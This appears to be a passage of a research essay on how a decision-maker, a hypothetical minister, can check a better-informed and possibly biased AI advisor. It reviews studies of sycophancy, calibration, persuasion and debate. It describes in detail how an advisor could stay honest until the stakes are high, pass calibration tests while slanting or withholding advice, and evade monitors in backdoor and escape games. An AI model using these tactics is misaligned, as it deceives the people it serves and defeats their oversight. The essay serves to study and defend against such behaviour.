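An advisor that can guess what the minister will find out can also tell her about it first. Trial lawyers call this *stealing thunder*. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested it in two mock trials, with 257 students judging an assault case and 148 judging a negligence case. In both, a damaging fact did less harm when the side it hurt brought it up first than when the other side revealed it. The analysis suggested that the early admission worked by making that side more credible.

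Confessing to wrongdoing before someone else reveals it seems to have a real but modest effect on reputation. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combined six experiments with 1,573 students, who read about a politician who had taken a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. Students rated the man as more trustworthy (r = 0.13, where 0 means no effect), credible (0.09) and expert (0.08) when the story came from him than when it came from someone else. In the main experiment, his trustworthiness rating rose from 3.8 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 9, and to about 5.7 if he also explained why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem. The experiments didn't test whether anyone would take his advice.

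Some extra trust is reasonable, since an honest advisor would volunteer bad news too. But an advisor loses little by disclosing something its listener was about to discover. People seem to make some allowance for this. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research by Krylova and others in which confessions earned more credit when the truth was unlikely to have come out anyway. The minister could likewise give the advisor credit only for awkward facts she wouldn't have found. She may misjudge which facts those are if the advisor knows her habits better than she realizes.

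Early disclosure can also change what a fact seems to mean. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that mock jurors came to see the evidence as less damaging, even when the lawyer who revealed it did nothing to play it down. An advisor could go further and supply the interpretation, for example by telling the minister that her engineer will probably mention flooding, and that engineers of his generation always do. When he mentions it, he seems to confirm what the advisor told her. But the advisor could have predicted this just from knowing that the site floods, so the successful prediction is no reason to discount his objection.

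The tactic seems to depend on people not noticing it. In the experiments by Dolnik and colleagues, it stopped working once the opposing lawyer told the jurors that it had been used on them. Similarly, *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that companies benefited from announcing their own bad news before the press did when readers were not explicitly aware that the announcement was meant to persuade them. A member of the minister's staff whose job was to point out such tactics might therefore help, even without knowing anything about the project.

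*Inoculation* prepares people more thoroughly by teaching them about a misleading argument or technique, often through a weakened example and a rebuttal, before they encounter it. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and did not make them more suspicious or more trusting overall. The second result matters to the minister, because a general distrust of advice would lead her to reject good advice too.

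The advisor could use the same method to make her resist the engineer's objection. Simchon and colleagues' experiments were about unreliable news, so they don't measure how well people can be inoculated against sound evidence. But the method doesn't obviously require the argument to be wrong, and an advisor that could predict the objection could have a rebuttal ready before she heard it.

### Telling her what she hopes to hear

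The minister's advisor always leans towards approval. A system with no stake in the project may still slant its advice towards what the listener would like to believe. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that is better informed than the person it advises and whose objective combines accuracy with how well off that person feels. It therefore slants its messages towards what the person would like to be true.

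People who understand this tilt can filter out its predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from a neutral advisor, because the AI's messages also become less responsive to the facts. Suppose a system scores projects out of 100. If it adds ten points whenever the minister seems to hope for approval, she can subtract them. If it gives 70 to every project that deserves between 50 and 70, so as not to disappoint her, she can't recover the differences between them. Egorov and Sonin find that greater sophistication helps people interpret the AI's messages but can make the messages themselves worse. People who underestimate the tilt mistake accommodation for information, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts, and people with opposing preferences come to disagree more.

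Better-informed people receive advice that is more informative and less tilted, probably because flattering messages do less to change the mind of someone who already has good evidence, so the AI gains less from sending them. Their information therefore acts as a check on the AI, as the engineer's did.

Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion matters least when people already believe what they would like to be true, and most when their hopes and beliefs diverge. This runs against the usual worry about echo chambers. By this reasoning, a minister who had promised voters a bridge but privately doubted it was sound would be in a worse position than a colleague who had never doubted it.

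Their model suggests a test that requires no ground truth. Varying a person's stated preferences and stated beliefs independently shows how strongly the AI's answers respond to the facts, even though the facts stay the same. The minister's staff could ask about one project in many separate conversations, sometimes saying they hope it goes ahead and sometimes that they hope it doesn't, and pairing each hope with good odds in some conversations and poor odds in others. South Korean politicians tried a rough version of this when they put their rival questions to Gemini, but they changed the question along with the slant, so nobody could tell which had changed the answer.

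*AI Pandering*, a study that used invented personas, found that chatbots' political answers shifted quickly towards the user's views, most strongly for extreme personas. The effect on real people's choices is less clear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) randomly assigned people facing various decisions to chat with an ordinary AI, chat with an AI instructed to be more sycophantic, or not chat at all. The ordinary AI presented its advice in a way that favored what each person was already inclined to do. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together on average after talking to it. This convergence was statistically detectable in 10 of the 30 decisions. The AI detectably drove people apart in only one, which is about what chance alone would produce.

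The more sycophantic AI brought people together less, but Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the information in the advice generally outweighed the tilt. They also found that participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic advice and that leading models weren't becoming more sycophantic over time. These results are reassuring about an AI that tries to please whoever is asking, but they are weaker evidence about the minister's advisor, which pushes everyone towards approval whatever they were inclined to do.

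## Does a good record of past advice protect the decision-maker?

Slanted explanations would worry the minister less if she could see how the advisor's earlier recommendations had turned out. She may not be able to judge a bridge today, but in ten years she will know whether it carries the traffic. A long record of such outcomes seems like a strong check on the advisor.

The usual standard for a good record is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 50% chance happen half the time, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on. This test exposes some very bad advice. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed political and economic pundits from 1985 to 2005. The optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came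 true 12% of the time.

Checking calibration wouldn't expose the minister's advisor. When she has no engineer, an advisor following the 3/7 rule in effect says "50%" about 60 of every 100 projects and "0%" about the other 40. Half of the 60 are good and none of the 40 are, so the advisor is perfectly calibrated.

A second measure, the *Brier score*, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where a good project counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Lower scores are better. All four forecasters in the table are perfectly calibrated.

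| Forecaster | Forecasts per 100 projects | Brier score | Minister right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell projects apart | 30% for all | 0.21 | 70 |
| Honest, partly informed | 60% for 25, 20% for 75 | 0.18 | 75 |
| Knows everything, wants approval | 50% for 60, 0% for 40 | 0.15 | 70 |
| Knows everything, honest | 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 0 | 100 |

The advisor that wants approval scores better than the honest forecaster who knows less, yet the minister does better with the honest one. The first advisor gets its higher score by being certain about 40 bad projects that the minister would have rejected anyway. Its record also can't show that it is withholding information, because an honest forecaster who could recognize only 40 of the 70 bad projects would make the same forecasts.

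The score would do more to deter misleading advice if the advisor had to pay for its errors, as in the bets on the engineer's opinion. If it paid K times its squared error, saying "50%" about a bad project would cost it K/4. Setting K to four times the value of an approval would therefore cancel the advisor's gain from getting the project approved.

### Passing the test in ignorance

A calibrated record doesn't even show that a forecaster knows anything. If it rains every second day, someone who always says 50% is calibrated. Forecasts of 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry day would be far more useful, but they aren't calibrated.

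That forecaster benefited from regular weather, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can become calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does, if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. A forecaster that doesn't randomize can fail badly, because it might rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and stay dry whenever it was 50% or higher.

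The proof uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the weather to spoil the forecasts. If the forecaster knew the opponent's method, including any random element, it could work out the chance of rain each day and announce that figure, rounded, and over a long period it would be calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then guarantees that a single random method of forecasting works against every opponent, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which one it faces.

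In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended this result to any test that ends after a limited time and almost always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For every such test, there is a method that lets an ignorant forecaster pass just as reliably. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this. As Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, a random choice among such tests is itself such a test, so the theorem covers it too.

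Researchers later found tests that resist manipulation, but each has a drawback. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed one that a true forecaster passes and an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. Such tests use the forecaster's whole method, including what it would have predicted if events had gone differently, and may take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster. A human expert could hardly supply all those predictions, but anyone with a copy of an AI system could at least run it on invented histories.

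Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra instead designed a test that relies on computational difficulty. It treats the outcomes as a long number followed by a list of its factors, and fails any forecaster who didn't expect a correct list when one appears. To pass without knowing what produces the outcomes, a forecaster would need a fast way to factor large numbers. Passing such a test may therefore be weaker evidence of knowledge when the forecaster has a great deal of computing power than when it has a modest amount.

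The most practical remedy is to add a second forecaster. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed sorting cases by what the other forecasters predicted, then checking whether each forecaster is calibrated within every group. They showed that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass this test.

The minister could use the engineer who is right 60% of the time in this way, even if she consulted him only afterwards to audit the record. Among projects that the advisor rated at 50%, 60% of those the engineer likes turn out well, compared with 40% of those he dislikes. This difference means that the advisor either lacks information he has or is withholding some. She would need about 200 such projects to be reasonably sure of the difference. An advisor that could predict the engineer's opinions 9 times in 13 would pass this test too, because his opinion would then add nothing to its recommendations.

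### What a biased advisor can gain while staying calibrated

The main problem with an advisor that knows far more than the minister is that it may want to influence the decision. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study how much an expert who knows the true probabilities can gain by influencing the decision without failing a calibration test. In each period the expert announces a probability. If its past forecasts pass the test, the decision-maker treats the new one as accurate and acts on it. If they fail, the expert receives a heavy penalty. The expert doesn't have to commit to a forecasting rule in advance, and the decision-maker needs no prior beliefs about the events or the expert's methods.

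In Jain and Perchet's example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so the true chance of rain is always 80% or 20%. An expert who says 60% or 40% can still pass a calibration test. It says 60% on two-thirds of the days when the true chance is 80% and on one-third of the days when it is 20%, so it rains on 60% of the days with that forecast. An expert who says 100% or 0% fails, because some days stay dry after a forecast of certain rain. Jain and Perchet prove that, in general, a calibrated expert can blend its true forecasts into vaguer ones in the long run but can't make them sharper.

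If the events follow a stable random pattern, a biased expert's best long-run payoff is exactly what it could get by committing to its favorite rule in advance. For the minister's advisor, that is the 3/7 rule, and the advisor can now get 60 approvals in a hundred from it without any commitment. The record makes the advisor's recommendations believable, but only the advisor benefits.

The advisor's knowledge still matters. An advisor that couldn't tell good projects from bad ones could stay calibrated by always saying 30%, but it would get no projects approved.

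An advisor with no stake in any particular decision may also give vaguer forecasts than it could. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that gains reputation from precise forecasts but keeps users on its site longer with vague ones. When the true probabilities are 5% and 95%, its best policy can be to announce 15% and 85%.

A good record gives the decision-maker some protection. Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done better in the long run by always responding to a particular forecast with some other action. The minister therefore does no worse than the 70% she would manage alone. But this guarantee covers the average over the whole record, and an advisor can still choose when to give harmful advice.

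Suppose a decision-maker follows an advisor's recommendations as long as at least half of all the projects it has recommended were good. The advisor honestly recommends only the 30 good projects among the first hundred. It can then recommend all of the next 75, good or bad, before the share of good ones drops below half. On average, she is right 70% of the time over the 175 projects, but only 30% of the time over the last 75. Jain and Perchet show that an expert can sometimes gain from this kind of switch. In one of their games, the expert uses two forecasts honestly for the first half of the time and then swaps their meanings. A decision-maker who keeps doing what has worked best so far is slow to notice, and the expert's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.55.

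The minister could catch a run of 75 bad months by looking at recent projects separately. She couldn't catch a single lie that way.

### Honest until it matters

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile adviser therefore has a reason to be honest for a while, but may eventually benefit from using that credibility to deceive the decision-maker.

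Suppose the minister thinks the advisor is 60% likely to be honest and 40% likely to be biased, meaning that it wants every project approved. No rule binds the advisor, she has no engineer, and she learns afterwards whether each project she approved was good. Ten small projects come first, each worth 1 to both sides, followed by a large one worth 100. A wrong decision loses her the value of the project.

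A biased advisor tells the truth about all ten small projects. Lying about one would gain it 1, but she would find out and ignore it when the large project came up. Then it recommends the large project whatever the truth is. The minister can work all this out and still do no better than to follow its advice, because her belief that the large project is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.52.

Her trust in the advisor is still 60% at that point. Both kinds of advisor would have been right about all ten small projects, so she can't tell from the record which kind she has, and a record of a hundred small projects wouldn't help. If the advisor is in fact biased, she decides at least ten of the eleven projects correctly but still loses 70 on average, compared with 33 if she had ignored the advisor and rejected everything.

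An advisor's record is evidence of honesty only where a biased advisor might have lied. Correct recommendations of good projects don't count, because a biased advisor would have made them too. Suppose the decision-maker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the advisor is honest, which is too low for her to approve a large project. She also thinks a biased advisor would lie about a bad small project a quarter of the time. If the advisor honestly reports that a small project is bad, her trust rises to 57%, which is just enough for her to approve the large one.

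Hiding the stakes from the advisor therefore helps. If the large project could be any of the eleven and the advisor can't tell which, each is worth 10 to it on average. On every project but the last, a lie would then lose it at least as much in later approvals as it gained. If the advisor tells the truth whenever lying brings no net gain, it lies only about the last project, and the decision-maker's average loss with a biased advisor falls from 70 to 7. If the advisor also doesn't know which project is the last, and always thinks another of the same average value is at least 77% likely to follow, it never lies.

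Dividing a large decision into stages works in a similar way, as long as the decision-maker learns the truth about each stage before she decides on the next. She could build a railway in stages like this, but not a dam, because its foundations may hold for years before they fail.

She could also vary the stakes by adding a decoy early on, a project that looks like the advisor's best chance but that she already knows is bad. A biased advisor would recommend it and give itself away, while an honest report would raise her trust from 60% to 100%. This works only if the advisor is fooled, and a far better-informed advisor may recognize the decoy. Hiding the stakes from it is also difficult, since the description of a dam shows that it is a dam. The stakes that matter are the advisor's, and she may not know which project it cares about most.

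### What AI forecasting records show

AI systems now have public forecasting records, including from contests on the platform Metaculus, where they answer the same questions as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie, although individual professionals still took the top four places. The gap between the teams had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability 22% higher than the AI team did, and a gap of 0.26 means about 0.3% higher.

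The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark, where the human forecasters have outstanding records. These comparisons with other forecasters show clearly that the AI systems have a lot of knowledge, and they are much better evidence of it than calibration alone.

Some of that knowledge may come from other forecasters, though. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. An advisor would have no such price to draw on for the minister's bridge.

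The questions also differ from hers. *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers the previous round, gives examples such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the answers came within weeks or months. The makers of the AI systems competed for a share of $50,000 by being accurate, and their systems had no obvious reason to favor one answer. In Sobel's terms, these are small matters, on which even a biased advisor would be honest. The contests measure what a system can tell people, but not what it would tell a minister if it wanted her approval.

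Rare events are a harder problem. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, people who say 0% have a better record than those who correctly say 2%, and there is a two-thirds chance that this lasts at least 20 years. Even if one catastrophe occurs in 50 years, the correct forecaster's Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0196 against 0.0200. A logarithmic score would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only after the catastrophe. Foster and Vohra's survey describes fund managers who exploit the same weakness, using derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding a risk of large losses.

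A good average can also hide errors in particular fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

A minister mostly needs to know what will happen if she approves a project. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts thought they were still behind the best human forecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead her. If she tends to approve projects when the economy is strong, the projects she approves will tend to do well, but that doesn't mean approving this one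 would be wise. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, but a government can't do that with a real decision.

Her own decisions also determine which outcomes enter the record, because she never learns whether a bridge she rejected would have been good. This doesn't matter much with an advisor that favors approval, because its lies lead her to approve bad projects and she sees how they turn out. An advisor that favored rejection could call most good projects bad and keep a record with no visible errors. To catch it, she would sometimes have to approve a project against its advice.

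## How do people and weaker AI systems fare in experiments against better-informed AI?

The AI systems in forecasting contests had no incentive to mislead anyone. Researchers have to instruct an AI to argue for one side regardless of the truth to find out how people cope with that.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift in agreement relative to the shift after a chat about a neutral topic.

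| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most then returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still finished about four points behind the AI.

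The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 90 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Persuaders who made more claims generally changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate ones.

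Participants could barely tell when claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

Participants' prior knowledge helped them a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures don't show how far knowledge protects people from persuasion in general, because they only compare the AI with human persuaders. The researchers had also told the AI to rely on supplying information with everyone, so it made no special effort to get around what people knew.

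A changed opinion about a policy doesn't prove that anyone was misled, because the ratings had no correct answer. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. This fading is more reassuring about voters than about a minister, who may sign an approval soon after being persuaded.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. In experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI systems were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

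### Eight weeks or one conversation

Participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation about a subject someone else chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

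The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit down for a persuasive conversation. Shortly before, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

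Both are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will quietly shift opinion across a whole country. But the minister's consultation is more like the single conversation, because she raises the subject herself, wants to hear the case and decides soon afterwards. The two treatments differed in the time spent on the policy as well as in openness, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding an AI's aim weakens its arguments.

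Another experiment suggests the opposite. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was intended to persuade them reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. A label had little effect. Information about the advisor's aim protected people here, and the minister already has that information. A decision-maker who didn't know that her advisor favored approval would be easier to persuade.

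People may also use their own knowledge less when they talk to an AI. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI always argued against them, but the researchers told some of them that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people in pilot studies thought of an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

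The minister could use what the engineer told her to argue with the advisor, but she might do better to test it on a colleague, because arguing in the chat would reveal the engineer's opinion to the advisor.

### A quiz with right answers

To test whether persuasion makes people more or less accurate, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took it alone. Others chatted about each question with a human or AI persuader randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding.

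The researchers told quiz takers that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful" and banned them from searching the web, so their only independent information was what they already knew or could work out. The researchers tested the second AI, DeepSeek v3, later and with a partly different set of questions, so the scores for people working alone differ. The averages in the table give equal weight to right and wrong advice.

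| Persuader | Score when it argued for the right answer (%) | Score when it argued for the wrong answer (%) | Average (%) | Score alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 | 75.3 |

The quiz takers could have matched their solo score by ignoring the persuader. On average, those who talked to a person scored the same as they would have alone, and those who talked to an AI scored somewhat lower. The guarantee that advice can't hurt on average didn't apply to them, because they didn't know how often the persuader would mislead them.

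The minister would suffer more from being this easy to sway. Her advisor always argues for approval, which is the right answer for only 30 projects in a hundred. If she responded as the quiz takers did to Claude, she would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 70% if she rejected everything. This estimate is rough because the quiz takers, unlike her, had no reason to lean towards either answer.

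People's own knowledge made a difference over the course of the quiz. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. There was no significant fall when it argued for right answers, so people didn't simply stop listening. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterward, compared with 72.6% before. There was no such drop with human persuaders, which makes it less likely that these people followed Claude less just because they knew the answers and needed less advice.

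So a person who catches an AI in one error can be warier of its advice on the next question. Errors were easy to catch here because the answer the AI argued for was drawn at random, and it was often a wrong one that the person could recognize. An advisor that could predict what the person knew would lie only on questions the person couldn't judge.

Outside information can also help after an AI has misled someone. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people whose AI had promoted the theory rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterward. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

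Telling the AI to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. That restriction would help the minister less, because the AI can still mislead her by selecting which accurate facts to present.

### Questions about a hidden story

The quiz takers knew something about most of the questions. In another kind of experiment, the judge starts with almost no information, while the AI has the full evidence. In one version, called *consultancy*, an AI reads a text that the judge can't see and argues for one of two answers to a question about it. The judge can ask the AI questions before choosing an answer. The AI argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

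*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science fiction stories several thousand words long to compare consultancy with *debate*, in which two AI systems that have both read the story argue for opposite answers. The experts could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

| What the judge had | Human judges right (%) | AI judge right (%) |
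|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60 | 48 |
| One AI consultant | 78 | 54 |
| Two AI debaters | 88 | 76 |

An AI judge that could read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time.

The consultant is much like the minister's advisor when the advisor is bound by no rule, so the judge should learn nothing just from which answer it favors. Talking to it still raised human judges' accuracy by 18 percentage points.

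Some of that gain probably came from the verified quotations, and some from the AI systems being bad at defending wrong answers. They often conceded when assigned one, although the researchers chose the questions and instructions to discourage this. An advisor trying to win approval would concede less often, so 78% may be too optimistic for a real adversary.

The consultant chose which quotations to submit, knowing that a program would check them. The check stopped it from inventing passages but couldn't reveal passages the consultant left out. Human judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the important quotations out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

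Khan and colleagues also made the consultants more persuasive by having each one write several versions of an argument and using another AI to pick the most convincing. The more persuasive the consultants became, the less accurate the AI judge was, because this process improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. Choosing the most convincing arguments was enough to mislead the judge, even without training the consultants to deceive, as Kumar and Garrabrant had feared with the transit designs.

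Against a single consultant, better reasoning couldn't make up for missing parts of the story. Replacing the AI judge with a stronger model hardly improved accuracy, and taking a majority vote of several judgments made it slightly worse.

### A second AI that has read the same story

In debates, a stronger judge and a majority vote each improved accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved accuracy, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

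Schwartzstein and Sunderam's work suggests that a second advisor would help little, because the minister would favor whichever explanation made the facts seem least surprising. In the story experiments, though, the second AI could also quote passages that the first had left out, and the judge could be sure the quotes were genuine. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read the debate, so the opposing debater seems to have helped them more than their own questions did.

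To get this kind of help, the minister would need a second system that knew as much as her advisor and argued sincerely for the other side. Khan and colleagues used debaters that were trained to be honest, and they warn that debate may not work with deceptive models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) add in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

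### As the gap in ability grows

In the story experiments, the experts' advantage was that they had read the text. Engels and colleagues studied what happens when the AI is also more capable than whoever oversees it. They had AI systems of different abilities play four games, with one side trying to deceive or escape and the other trying to prevent it. They rated each system's skill in each role on the Elo scale from chess, where the overseer's chance of winning is

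1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game therefore wins one time in 11. A system rated 400 points higher in general ability may have a larger or smaller advantage in a particular game, so the researchers fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer.

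They then used the lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The calculation allows for oversight in stages, where a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5 |
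| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4 |

A judge who guessed at random between two sides would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others. More encouragingly, on a set of general-knowledge questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. But on another set of questions, neither side improved much with ability. Engels and colleagues modeled these debates on an earlier experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They cite that experiment, along with the work on hidden stories, as evidence that a weaker judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger AI.

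The judges in these debates had only their own general knowledge and the transcript. In the backdoor game, the overseer could see the entire program except its comments, but only the opponent knew which input would trigger the flaw. More capable opponents won more often because they were more likely to write a flaw that worked. The overseer was as likely to catch a working flaw from a strong system as from a weak one.

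Even the strongest opponents barely won half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% success rate depends heavily on extending the fitted lines. The wargame result is also weak evidence about real escapes, because another AI made up the events and decided who had won.

### Changing what the judge can check

None of these experiments gave judges a separate clue, like the engineer's opinion, and varied how accurate it was or how well the AI could predict it. So they don't test the main predictions about the minister, such as that a weak engineer makes a committed advisor more truthful unless the advisor can predict the engineer's opinion. Burdea and colleagues did vary whether a receiver could see one of the sender's two cards, but their senders were students.

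In the closest test with AI advisors, Khan and colleagues varied what the experts could present to the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The experts could present arguments without verified quotations, quotations without arguments, or both, as in the main experiment.

Without verified quotations, the judge was less accurate in both consultancy and debate, because an expert with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge did best when the experts could only quote. Its accuracy fell considerably when they could also argue in their own words, since the arguments mostly helped whichever expert was wrong.

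The AI systems in this test could anticipate the check perfectly, since they knew that a program would compare every quotation with the story. The check still helped, because they couldn't get a false quotation past the program. The minister could try something similar by asking her advisor for the documents relevant to a project and reading them before its case for approval. She would still need someone else to look for documents the advisor had left out.

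## Which kinds of ground truth are hardest to fake?

The AI systems in the story experiments knew exactly how a program would check their quotations, and they still couldn't get it to accept a false one. The engineer is a weaker check in this respect, because his opinion stops helping the minister once the advisor can predict it. A few other kinds of ground truth also work even when the advisor expects them, but they mostly settle narrow questions, and the minister can easily think they have settled more.

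### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in *Lean*, a programming language that spells out every logical step. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid. Anyone who trusts the kernel can therefore accept the theorem without following the argument or trusting its author, even if the software that found the proof is enormous, secret or deceptive.

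In late November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Roughly, the theorem means that some simply defined quantities take an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications to calculate as they get larger. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude found the proof and wrote both a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. When the proof came out, Lean's kernel had checked every step, but no mathematician had checked the argument. About four hours later, OpenAI released its own proof, which differed at some key steps (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Its Lean version ran to about 440,000 lines (凤凰网, 2026, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*).

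People can accept the proof without reading all those lines, but someone has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because the kernel can't check whether it means the same thing as the paper's title. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a set of numbers that includes 0, which makes this formal statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

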